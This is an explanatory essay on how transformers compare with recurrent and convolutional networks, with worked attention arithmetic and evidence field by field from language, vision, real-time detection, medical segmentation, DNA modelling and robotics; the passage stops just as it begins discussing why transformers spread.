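# Have transformers replaced recurrent and convolutional networks, and what does that show about the limits of AI?

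## How recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks work

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights or parameters, which a training program sets by working through examples. The transformer is a kind of neural network that eight researchers at Google introduced in 2017 for machine translation. Nearly every large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, now builds on it. Before 2017, most work on text and speech used recurrent networks, and most work on images used convolutional networks.

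Recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks all receive an input as a sequence of tokens, each a piece of a word or a patch of an image, and represent each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Transforming one vector is easy, but moving information between positions in the sequence is harder. To translate the word "it", for example, a network needs information about the noun that "it" stands for, which may be thirty words earlier. Recurrence, convolution and attention are three ways of moving this information, and most of the argument about which design should replace which is about the differences between them.

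### Recurrence

A recurrent network goes through the tokens in order and keeps a running summary. At step t it combines the new token's vector xₜ with the summary from the step before:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The summary hₜ, usually called the hidden state, is the same size after ten tokens as after ten thousand. In the simplest version, the network multiplies the old summary by one learned matrix and the new token by another, adds the results, and squashes each entry into the range from 0 to 1. It uses the same two matrices at every step, so it can take inputs of any length.

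Plain recurrent networks are hard to train. Training works backwards from the error at the output to find how much each weight contributed to it, using a signal called the gradient. In a recurrent network the gradient passes back through every time step, and each step multiplies it by some factor. Over a hundred steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 makes it grow almost 14,000-fold. The shrinking, known as the vanishing gradient, is the usual reason a plain recurrent network fails to learn that one word depends on another a hundred words earlier.

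Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber's long short-term memory network (LSTM) of 1997 was built around this problem. It carries a second vector, the cell state cₜ, and controls it with gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step. In the form that *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) gives, with the standard output step added:

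- forget gate: fₜ = σ(Wᶠ[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + bᶠ)
- input gate: iₜ = σ(Wⁱ[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + bⁱ)
- candidate content: gₜ = tanh(Wᶜ[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + bᶜ)
- new cell state: cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ
- output gate: oₜ = σ(Wᵒ[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + bᵒ)
- new hidden state: hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Here σ squashes numbers into the range 0 to 1, tanh into −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The most important line is the one for the cell state, where old content is scaled only by the forget gate and then added to the new content. If that gate stays at 0.99, the gradient along the cell therefore still has 37% of its strength after a hundred steps.

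In *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) recount that the original LSTM had no forget gate and that others added it later. The same paper compares the standard design with eight variants on speech, handwriting and music, using 5,400 training runs. No variant did significantly better, and removing the forget gate or the final squashing function did the most harm. So by 2015 there was probably not much left to gain from changing the cell's design.

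*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) applied LSTMs to translation. One LSTM read an English sentence, and a second wrote the French, starting from the first one's final state, which had to represent the entire sentence in 8,000 numbers. Five such models together scored 34.8 BLEU, against 33.3 for a conventional system that translated phrase by phrase. (BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.) Feeding in the English sentence backwards raised a single model's score from 25.9 to 30.6. Reversal leaves the average distance between matching words unchanged, but it puts the first words of the two sentences close together, which gives training some short connections to start from. A gain of nearly five points from word order alone suggests that the distance between matching words was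 still a serious obstacle, even for an LSTM.

### Convolution

A convolutional network keeps no running summary. It slides a small filter along the input and computes the same weighted sum at each position, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) writes for a one-dimensional sequence as

yₜ = Σₖ wₖ xₜ₋ₖ₊₁, with k running from 1 to the filter's width K.

A convolutional filter with weights 1 and −1 can subtract the previous value in a sequence from the current one, turning 5, 5, 5, 9, 9 into 0, 0, 4, 0. The 4 marks the jump from 5 to 9, and the filter would detect the same jump anywhere in the sequence. On an image, the filter is a small square. A 3×3 filter over a greyscale image has nine weights, whatever the image's size. Training sets the weights, and a real layer has many filters side by side.

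A convolutional layer combines only neighbouring values. Stacking layers lets the network combine information from distant positions, because each later layer's filters cover outputs that already summarise a neighbourhood. In images, the features detected progress from edges in the lower layers to whole objects in the upper ones.

In a fully connected layer, every output has a separate weight for every input. As the textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) points out, convolutional networks are the subset of fully connected networks that respond to a shifted input with a shifted output. Choosing a convolutional network therefore rules out all other fully connected networks before any training data is used. An assumption built into a model before training is called an inductive bias. When the assumption holds, the network has fewer weights to learn and needs fewer examples. It mostly holds in photographs,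 since a cat in the left corner looks like a cat in the right corner. Recurrent networks also have an inductive bias, in favour of order and recent input.

Convolutional networks became dominant in computer vision through a benchmark, a fixed task with a fixed scoring rule for comparing systems. The ImageNet challenge gave every team about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and counted an error when the right category was not among a system's five best guesses. The 2012 winner, described by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, had five convolutional layers and 60 million parameters. Its error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed image features. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) calls 2012 a turning point, and later entries support this, since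 the vast majority of teams used deep convolutional networks in 2013 and almost all did in 2014. ResNet, the convolutional network that won in 2015, reduced the error rate to 3.57%, compared with about 5% for a trained human, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

### Attention, first as an addition to recurrence

In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) conjectured that holding a whole sentence in that single vector was a bottleneck for translation. Their recurrent network instead kept one vector for every source word. Before writing each French word, it scored all the source vectors against its current state, converted the scores to weights, and took the weighted average of the vectors. When it translated "European Economic Area" and wrote "zone", the weight fell on "Area", the last word of the English phrase.

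For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8. An attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.5, which still beat the model without attention trained on the longer sentences. Without attention, scores dropped steeply as sentences grew, while the attention model trained on the longer sentences held steady at 50 words and beyond.

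The results of Sutskever and colleagues do not quite fit this, because their LSTM handled long sentences well without attention. It did have a much larger memory of 8,000 numbers, compared with a layer of 1,000 units in the baseline that Bahdanau and colleagues used, and it also used the reversal trick. A larger memory evidently helps a network handle somewhat longer texts, but its size is still fixed and texts can always be longer.

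### Scaled dot-product attention, worked by hand

Self-attention applies the same idea within a single sequence. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which produces a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of all the tokens, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value goes into the result. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, write this as

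Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a query. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1.

Suppose the input is "Anna slept, she", treated as three tokens, and the layer is updating "she". The numbers below are invented. The query for "she" is (2, 0, 2, 0), so d = 4 and √d = 2.

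| Token | Key | Value | Query · key | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (10, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| slept | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |
| she | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (5, 5) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |

The output is 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 10) + 0.245 × (5, 5), or about (7.88, 2.12). The new vector for "she" comes mostly from the value vector for "Anna". The formula doesn't include distance, so if "Anna" had appeared two thousand tokens earlier with the same key, its score would still have been 4.

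Without the division by √d, the weights would have been much more uneven, at 0.867, 0.016 and 0.117. The effect grows with d. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so with the 64-entry queries of the 2017 model a typical score would be around 8 or −8. Softmax then puts almost all the weight on one token, and its gradient nearly disappears. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why unscaled attention had done badly with long vectors, and added the scaling to counter it.

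The layer does the same calculation for all three tokens at once, producing a 3×3 table of weights. For 1,000 tokens, the table has a million entries. This is full attention, and the table is why the computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. In a model that writes text, a mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so the output for "slept" can include information from "Anna" but not from "she".

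### The transformer block

A transformer is a stack of identical blocks, and attention is only part of each one.

A single attention step gives each token one weighted average, which blurs together information from different tokens. The 2017 model therefore splits its width of 512 into eight heads of 64. Each head has its own query, key and value matrices, and so its own pattern of weights. The layer joins the eight results and multiplies them by one more matrix. Together, the heads take about as much computation as a single full-width head. In the paper's tests, a single head scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting, and 32 very narrow heads also scored slightly below it.

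A feed-forward layer comes next, and works on every token separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The feed-forward layer expands each token's vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets any negative numbers to zero, and shrinks the vector back to 512. All the mixing between tokens happens in the attention layer. Vaswani and colleagues note that the feed-forward layer amounts to two convolutions with a filter of width one, so the transformer still contains a form of convolution.

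Both parts have a residual connection, which adds the part's input to its output. The block then rescales the sum to a standard range. The addition gives the gradient a direct route down through the stack. The transformer took this technique from earlier networks. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) found that plain stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers, barely at six and very poorly beyond eight. They used residual connections to train eight layers in the reading half and eight in the writing half.

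The attention formula ignores word order, so on its own it would give each word the same vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". To prevent this, the model adds a second vector to each token's vector. This second vector depends only on the token's position and is built from sine and cosine waves with wavelengths from 2π to about 60,000 tokens. Position vectors learned in training worked about as well, scoring 25.7 BLEU on the development test against 25.8 for the sine and cosine version.

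The original transformer had an encoder of six blocks that processed the source sentence and a decoder of six blocks that produced the translation. Each decoder block had an extra attention layer that used the encoder's output. The base version had 65 million parameters and the big one 213 million. Later systems mostly use only the encoder or only the decoder. Many language models that generate text, including the GPT series, use only the decoder, as Aalto University's *Transformers* explains, while encoder-only models suit tasks such as classifying a text.

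### Writing one token at a time

During training, the full text is available, so a transformer can process every position in parallel. When generating text, however, it has to run once per token, much as a recurrent network does, because each new token depends on the one before.

On each of those runs, the program needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens to process the newest token's query. The mask prevents later tokens from changing these keys and values, so the program computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache. The cache has a separate entry for every token, so it grows with the text. A decoder with the 2017 dimensions, six layers of width 512, has to keep 6,144 numbers per token for its self-attention, or about 614 million after 100,000 tokens. The LSTM of Sutskever and colleagues would still hold only 8,000, because a recurrent network's memory stays the same size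 and it must discard some of what it reads.

Current models use various methods to shrink the cache. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. In multi-head latent attention, developed by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, the model stores a compressed version of the keys and values and reconstructs them when needed. In *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*, Raschka describes grouped-query attention as the standard replacement for the 2017 design. Both methods reduce the amount stored per token, but the cache still grows with every token.

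### What each design costs

Vaswani and colleagues argued for self-attention based on the computation per layer, the number of steps that must run in sequence, and the length of the path a signal travels between distant positions. For n tokens, vectors of width d = 512 and filters of width k = 3, their formulas give the following.

| | Self-attention | Recurrent | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
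| Computation per layer | n² · d | n · d² | k · n · d² |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.51 billion | 0.26 billion | 0.79 billion |
| 100,000 tokens | 5,120 billion | 26 billion | 79 billion |
| Sequential steps | constant | n | constant |
| Longest path | constant | n | about n/k, or log n to base k with gaps in the filter |

Attention takes n/d times as much computation as recurrence, where n is the number of tokens and d is the length of the vector representing each token. With d at 512, attention takes about twice as much computation at 1,000 tokens and about 195 times as much at 100,000. It takes less than recurrence below 512 tokens, which was the normal case in translation, where most sentences have 20 or 30 words.

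These formulas drop constant factors and leave out the rest of the block, which makes attention look worse at moderate lengths than it is. In a full count of multiplications per token, the query, key, value and output matrices take 4d², the feed-forward layer takes 8d², and the scoring and averaging take 2n·d. At 1,000 tokens, the scoring and averaging, whose total grows with the square of the length, are only a quarter of the block's work. They equal the rest at n = 6d, roughly 3,000 tokens, and make up 97% of the total by 100,000 tokens, so the quadratic growth is a problem for long texts.

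Recurrence loses badly on sequential steps. Graphics processors (GPUs) get their speed from doing thousands of multiplications at once, and an LSTM layer cannot start on token 500 until it has finished token 499. (Newer linear recurrent layers avoid this during training, so the recurrent column describes the LSTM generation.)

The paper's table makes convolution look slightly better on path length than it generally is. It lists a logarithmic figure, which the text restricts to dilated convolutions, whose filters skip over positions at regular gaps. Seven layers of dilated width-3 filters can link the two ends of a 1,000-token text, while ordinary filters of that width need hundreds of layers. Both paths are shorter than an LSTM's, and *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring and Auli, 2017) made that argument for translating with convolutions alone a month before the transformer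 appeared.

Vaswani and colleagues also suggested handling long inputs by restricting attention to a neighbourhood of r tokens, as sliding-window attention does today. This reduces the computation to r · n · d but lengthens the path to about n/r layers. With a window of 1,000 tokens on a 100,000-token text, scoring takes a hundredth of the computation, and a signal needs about a hundred layers to cross from one end to the other.

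### The results of 2017

Researchers usually measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as single additions or multiplications. Vaswani and colleagues estimated the number of FLOPs for their own models and competing ones from the training time, the number of processors and each processor's speed.

| System | Design | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | FLOP, English–German |
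|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | LSTM with attention | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Gehring and Auli | convolution with attention | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, base | attention only | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | attention only | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

In German, the big transformer scored almost four points more than Google's LSTM system for the same estimated computation, and even the base model beat the best previous ensemble, a combination of several convolutional models that scored 26.4. The results for French were closer. The base transformer scored below both rivals, and the paper gives the big model's score as 41.8 in its abstract and results table but 41.0 in the running text. The lower figure would still beat every earlier single model, but not the best ensemble, which scored 41.3.

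The base transformer trained in 12 hours and the big one in three and a half days, both on eight P100 processors. The LSTM system of Wu and colleagues took about six days on 96 K80s to train for English-to-French translation. That is about 576 processor-days, roughly twenty times the big transformer's 28. Because the P100 is more than three times as fast as the K80, the big transformer used about a sixth as much computation.

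Wu and colleagues had people rate translations from 0 to 6 and found that a small gain in BLEU did not raise the ratings. Extra tuning lifted their neural system from 40.4 to 41.2 BLEU, but its rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. Before that tuning, the system was 3.4 BLEU points ahead of an older phrase-based system, and people rated it higher, at 4.46 against 3.87. These results suggest that readers would probably notice the transformer's lead in German but perhaps not its lead in French. The rivals' scores also came from other teams with their own tuning, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the architecture.

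Transformers were soon used for much more than translation. Their largest successes came with pretraining, in which developers first train a network on a huge body of unlabelled data with a general task, such as predicting the next token, and then adapt it to particular uses. According to Aalto University, BERT had 340 million parameters in 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. The largest training runs likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That is over four million times the computation used to train the big transformer model of 2017.

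### Two meanings of "default"

People often call the transformer the default architecture. They can mean either that practitioners try it first on a new problem or that the systems with the best results use it.

The network people use most can differ from the one that performs best. A hospital team with a few thousand X-rays and one graphics card might sensibly start from a small pretrained convolutional network, even if a vision transformer, which takes image patches as its tokens, holds the record on the relevant benchmark. Conversely, most people may choose a standard transformer because the software is good and they have experience with it, while the strongest systems have begun to combine transformers with something else. Downloads and deployments are evidence of what people use, while benchmark records and published model designs are evidence of what the strongest systems use.

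## Which fields have switched to transformers and which have not

Language processing switched to transformers first and most completely. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues called the transformer the de facto standard for language in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It was still the standard in 2025, when Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, who were building an alternative, acknowledged in *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* that hybrid models had struggled to displace it. Hybrids keep some attention layers and replace the rest with layers that need less computation.

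### Photographs

Computer vision switched to transformers later, partly because attention over pixels takes so much computation. A 224 × 224 photograph has about 50,000 pixels, and attention over all of them would need a table of 2.5 billion weights for every head. The Vision Transformer (ViT) of Dosovitskiy and colleagues cuts the image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, which leaves 196 tokens and a table of about 38,000 weights. Each square has 256 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers. A learned matrix turns these numbers into a token vector, and the model adds a learned position vector and passes the result to an ordinary transformer encoder.

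A ViT starts out with almost no information about how images are laid out. The squares run row by row, 14 to a row, and the model has to learn from examples that square 15 sits directly below square 1. A convolutional network has information about layout built in. This difference put the transformer at a disadvantage when data was limited. After pretraining on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, it scored below ResNets, but after pretraining on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 303 million images, it scored above them. On random subsets of JFT, one of the smaller ViTs did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed when both had 9 million images, and better when both had 90 million.

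The largest ViT had 632 million parameters and reached 88.55% on ImageNet. The best convolutional network, Noisy Student, had reached 88.5%, so their accuracy was nearly equal. But pretraining the ViT took 2,500 core-days on Google's TPU chips, compared with 12,300 for Noisy Student. In a more controlled comparison, with every model pretrained on JFT, ViTs needed a quarter to half as much computation as ResNets for the same performance. ResNet was a five-year-old design by then, so that comparison doesn't show how a modernised convolutional network would do with the same amount of computation.

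### The 2022 forecast

Neil Houlsby, one of the ViT researchers, told Quanta Magazine's *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?* in 2022 that vision transformers or their derivatives would quite likely replace convolutional networks in the "midterm future", though the successors might be existing models with self-attention added. The ImageNet rankings at the start of that year fitted his view. A model combining convolution and attention was first, an updated ViT was second, and convolutional networks without attention barely made the top ten. Atlas Wang of the University of Texas was more cautious in the same article. He pointed out that many new vision transformers had kept the best parts of convolution, and he expected future models to use both transformers and convolution.

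For large general-purpose vision models, Houlsby was right. The clearest example is DINOv3, a ViT with 7 billion parameters that Siméoni, Vo and colleagues at Meta (*DINOv3*, 2025) trained on about 1.7 billion images without any human labels. A smaller version of the 2020 ViT had scored 79.9% on ImageNet when trained without labels, four points less than with them. DINOv3 no longer has that problem. Its developers froze its weights, trained only a detector on top, and scored 66.1 on COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs in which a system has to draw a box around each object and name it. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards both finding the objects and placing the boxes tightly. DINOv3 beat specialised systems whose developers had tuned every weight for the task.

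But a 7-billion-parameter model is far too large for a phone or a camera, and Meta also released smaller versions. It made these by distillation, which means training a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Some are ViTs and others are ConvNeXts, a modern convolutional design. The ConvNeXt versions have 29 to 198 million parameters. *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026) uses them to spot faked images and describes them as designed to run on devices. So convolutional networks are still used here, but they learn much of what they do from a transformer.

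### Real-time detection and small devices

Houlsby's forecast is less accurate for detectors that have to keep up with live video. The latest version of YOLO, the best-known family of these detectors, relies on standard convolutional operations. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report COCO scores from 40.9 to 57.5 at 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds per image on a T4, a modest data-centre GPU. They also say YOLO remains the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. They work for the company that makes it and give no market figures, but the claim is plausible given how many devices the software supports.

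Transformers have overtaken YOLO detectors on accuracy. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector built on a pretrained ViT and reports that it was the first real-time detector to score above 60 on COCO, reaching 60.1 at 17.2 milliseconds on a T4. Its smallest version scored 48.0 in 2.3 milliseconds, while the medium version of YOLO11, the generation before YOLO26, took 5.1 milliseconds to score 48.3.

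COCO results may even overstate YOLO's performance. Robinson and colleagues also tested the models on 100 datasets from other domains, where the medium YOLO11 averaged 57.0 and the medium RF-DETR 61.7. The small YOLO11 averaged 56.4, so making YOLO bigger barely helped.

The newest challenger is *GTR* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which replaces attention in the main part of the network with a linear recurrent layer, a kind that can process many positions in parallel. The layer carries a fixed-size memory as it scans the grid of image patches. Each block scans in one direction, and successive blocks go left to right, right to left, down and then up. Each block also has a 3 × 3 convolution that mixes neighbouring patches. The researchers timed all the detectors on the same RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, and took the rivals' accuracy from the original papers.

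| Detector, large size | Main design | COCO score | Milliseconds per image | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | convolutional | 54.3 | 1.97 | 25 million |
| RF-DETR | transformer | 56.5 | 1.97 | 34 million |
| ECDet | transformer | 57.0 | 2.73 | 32 million |
| GTR | linear recurrent with convolution | 58.9 | 1.91 | 37 million |

GTR's lead can't all be credited to recurrence. It learned by distillation from a DINOv3 model, and the component that turns its features into boxes still follows a transformer design. It also had extra detection training on the Objects365 dataset. When neither model had that extra training, GTR scored 55.5 and ECDet scored 57.0. Recurrence does seem to make GTR faster at high resolution, because the work grows in proportion to the number of patches. Doubling the width and height of a 640 × 640 image raises the number of patches from 1,600 to 6,400, so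 full attention would need 16 times as many attention weights.

Jocher and colleagues give two reasons why people still use YOLO. First, standard convolutions convert easily to the many software formats that phones, cameras and embedded boards use, while transformer detectors often need special operations or fixed image sizes. Second, one YOLO codebase covers detection, outlining, pose estimation and classification.

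Robinson and colleagues, who have no reason to favour YOLO, ran into the conversion problem themselves. When they converted D-FINE, another transformer detector, to 16-bit numbers in the simplest way, its score on COCO fell from 55.1 to 0.5. They fixed it by changing an export setting, after which it scored 55.0, but a team without much expertise could easily have given up. (YOLO11 lost accuracy in the conversion as well, though only 1.4 points.)

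Memory matters too. The smallest YOLO11 has 2.6 million parameters and the smallest RF-DETR has 30.5 million, almost twelve times as many. They take about the same time per image on a T4, and RF-DETR scores eleven points higher, so the transformer is the better choice on a GPU. But RF-DETR won't fit on a chip with only a few megabytes to spare. D-FINE's smallest version, also a transformer, has just 3.8 million parameters and scores more than five points higher than the smallest YOLO11. Size alone therefore doesn't convincingly explain why small chips still use convolutional networks, and the ease of converting convolutions is probably the more lasting reason.

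### Medical scans

Convolutional networks are still widely used in medical imaging. The main task here is segmentation, which means labelling every point in a scan as, for example, kidney, tumour or neither. The usual network for this is the U-Net, which uses convolutions to shrink the image in steps and enlarge it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. *Medical Image Segmentation* (November 2026) says the U-Net still dominates the field.

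Many papers have claimed to beat the U-Net with transformers, but most of these claims did not hold up when tested. *nnU-Net Revisited* (Isensee, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 configurations on six datasets, nearly all trained from scratch and all within the memory of a single GPU. The baseline was nnU-Net, a program from 2018 that examines a dataset and chooses the U-Net's layout, patch size and training schedule. On kidney tumours, the dataset that separated the methods best, the original nnU-Net scored 86.0 and a larger version scored 88.7. The best transformer-based network scored 84.6, and the worst one run in the nnU-Net software scored 75.9.

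"nnU-Net Revisited" slightly overstates its results when it says that the transformers it tested failed to match the original nnU-Net. On heart scans, a transformer called nnFormer scored 92.4 and nnU-Net scored 91.5, though MedNeXt, a newer convolutional network, scored 92.7.

The main problem with the earlier claims was weak baselines. Authors had compared a new network with a badly configured U-Net, or given their own network more data or a bigger GPU. The typical paper that claimed an improvement had tested on only three datasets. When Isensee and colleagues removed the Mamba layers, a type of linear recurrent layer, from one network that had looked good, its scores barely changed.

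A lack of data may explain part of the U-Net's lead. The six datasets had between 30 and 1,251 scans, and a ViT does badly even with a million photographs. Isensee and colleagues tied their result to training from scratch on small datasets. *Primus* (Wald, Roy and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, suggests that the transformers were also badly designed. It removed the transformer blocks from nine popular networks that combined them with convolutions. Six of the networks lost less than 3% of their performance, and some improved, so the convolutional parts had accounted for most of the performance. When the training set was increased in stages to 1,000 scans, the transformer blocks became more useful in only four of the nine.

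They then built a better transformer. A standard ViT applied to a scan compresses a cube of 16 × 16 × 16 points, 4,096 values, into one token, so a small tumour can be lost before the first attention layer. Halving the side of the cube raised the average Dice score on four development datasets from 77.0 to 79.4. Adding position information that encodes relative distances in three dimensions raised it to 87.3, which suggests that the transformer had mainly lacked information about spatial layout.

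The final medium-sized version, PrimusV2, averaged 81.43 over nine datasets. The best two convolutional networks averaged 81.48 and 81.72, and the default nnU-Net averaged 80.73. PrimusV2 therefore roughly matched the best convolutional networks in a field where transformers had been well behind. However, it depends heavily on a few convolutional layers that prepare its tokens. With the transformer removed, the network still scored 84.0 on the development datasets, compared with 88.9 when complete.

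Large-scale pretraining put transformers ahead on photographs but has not done so for segmenting medical scans, which suggests that the amount of data is not all that matters. The best test so far is *nnFoundation* (Ulrich Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026), which pretrained a convolutional network and a ViT on the same 2.1 million scans. The convolutional network was better at segmentation across 34 datasets and beat nnU-Net by 1.9 Dice points on average, which none of the earlier pretrained models in the comparison had managed to beat. The ViT was better at searching for similar scans and writing reports. It also had the best average rank in classification, although its lead over the next few models was within the margin of error.

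This split makes sense. To outline a tumour, a network has to place a boundary to within a point or two, and nearby values carry most of the information. To write a report, it has to combine findings from all over the body. Still, 2.1 million scans is well short of the tens of millions of images at which ViT overtook ResNet, so a later crossover is possible. (A scan contains far more data than a photograph, which makes the two numbers hard to compare.)

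The three studies also share several authors, including the creators of nnU-Net, most of them at the German Cancer Research Center, which is a reason to look for outside confirmation. *Benchmarking CNN-based Models against Transformer-based Models for Abdominal Multi-Organ Segmentation* (2026) provides a little, in which the convolutional SegResNet beat three transformer-based networks at outlining abdominal organs. But it left out stronger networks of both types. SegResNet had scored below the original nnU-Net on all six datasets in 2024, and all three transformers had trailed PrimusV2.

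### Genomes

Many early language models for DNA were transformers modelled on BERT, but DNA is difficult for transformers. Its alphabet has only four letters, so a single letter carries little information, and its sequences are extremely long. A sequence of a million letters would need an attention table with a trillion entries.

The review *Transformer models in genomics* reports that most models for very long DNA sequences aren't transformers. HyenaDNA replaced attention with very long convolutions and could take in a million letters of DNA at once, about 500 times as many as the full-attention models of its day. Caduceus adapted Mamba to read in both directions, since both strands of DNA carry information.

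*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduces the largest system of this type, Evo 2, which has up to 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA. Ku and colleagues designed its architecture, StripedHyena 2, which cycles through convolutions that cover about seven letters, 128 letters, and the whole sequence. The architecture also includes some attention layers, five of the 32 layers in a 7-billion-parameter version.

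They compared designs at that size by training each on 400 billion letters and measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options left when the model predicts the next letter. Guessing evenly among the four letters would give 4. The all-attention model got 3.09 and the best mixture 2.83. Of the 2 bits of uncertainty in each letter, the all-attention model had removed 0.37 and the mixture 0.50, about a third more. At 7 and 40 billion parameters, the mixture also trained 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast as the team's own optimised transformer.

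Longer inputs seem to help. The 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity fell steadily from 2.78 to 2.60 as the researchers extended its input from 32,000 letters of DNA to about a million. They think convolutions suit DNA because they are good at filtering out noise and recalling short runs of letters, while attention is better suited to retrieving a particular item from far back in the input.

This comparison should be treated with caution because it comes from the team that designed the winning model, and it tests how well models predict the next letter. Biologists want to know other things, such as whether a mutation is harmful, and a lower perplexity doesn't guarantee a better answer. There are few independent comparisons. In *DNA Language Models*, Karpinsky, Mozziconacci and Delcey (2026) call systematic benchmarks of transformers against convolutional models scarce, and ask whether transformers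 improve results enough to justify their expensive pretraining. *GENEB* (2026), a survey and benchmark of such models, has the phrase "Why Genomic Models Are Hard to Compare" in its full title.

### Image generation, proteins and robots

Transformers moved into image generation soon after image recognition. In a 2021 paper, Wang combined two transformers into a system that generated faces, and trained it on more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities. Quanta Magazine reported that, by a standard automatic score, its faces were at least as convincing as those from convolutional networks, although only at moderate resolution. Siméoni and colleagues also cite image generators from 2025 that use the features of pretrained vision transformers.

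AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, also has transformer components. It quickly predicts structures that used to take up to a decade of laboratory analysis to determine. Having these components doesn't make it a transformer, and its success doesn't show how much is due to attention.

In robotics, the choice between transformers and convolutional networks was still open in 2025, at least for processing camera images. *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025) compares a small ViT distilled from DINOv3 with ResNet-18, a small version of the 2015 convolutional network, as the camera encoder of a robot controller. It tests each encoder trained from scratch, with frozen pretrained weights, and with fine-tuned pretrained weights. Only the first comparison isolates the effect of architecture, because in the other two the ViT benefits from pretraining on 1.7 billion images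 and the ResNet from pretraining on 1.3 million.

None of these comparisons covers speech recognition, video generation, game playing, or weather and time-series forecasting, and results on kidneys or DNA are a poor guide to which design leads in those fields.

| Field | Leading design | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Transformer, with hybrids as challengers | Strong. Developers of rival designs concede it |
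| General-purpose image models | Transformer | Strong. DINOv3 scores 66.1 on COCO with frozen weights |
| Real-time detection on a GPU | Transformer or linear recurrent | Moderate. Same-hardware timings, but different training data |
| Detection on small devices | Convolutional | Moderate for ease of deployment, weak for market share |
| Segmentation of 3D medical scans | Convolutional, with PrimusV2 level when trained from scratch | Fairly strong. Many datasets, but mostly one research group |
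| Search and reports from medical scans | Transformer | Moderate. One large study |
| Long DNA sequences | Convolution with a few attention layers | Moderate. Large gap in perplexity, few independent tests |
| Image generation | Transformers gaining ground | Weak. One face-generation result from 2021 |
| Protein structure | Systems with transformer components | Weak on how much attention contributes |
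| Robot vision | Unsettled | Weak. Pretraining data differ between the designs |

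## Why transformers spread: the case from design and the case from hardware

Some researchers think transformers spread because attention is a better way of moving information between tokens. Others think attention happened to fit the available chips and software. If the design matters most, rival architectures should perform worse on any machine. If the fit matters more, a rival could catch up once someone writes equally good software for it or adapts it to the chips.

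### The case from design

A transformer trains on every position of a text at once. An LSTM processes a text one step at a time, so it can only keep a GPU busy by processing many texts in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that this gets harder with long texts, because fewer of them fit in memory together.

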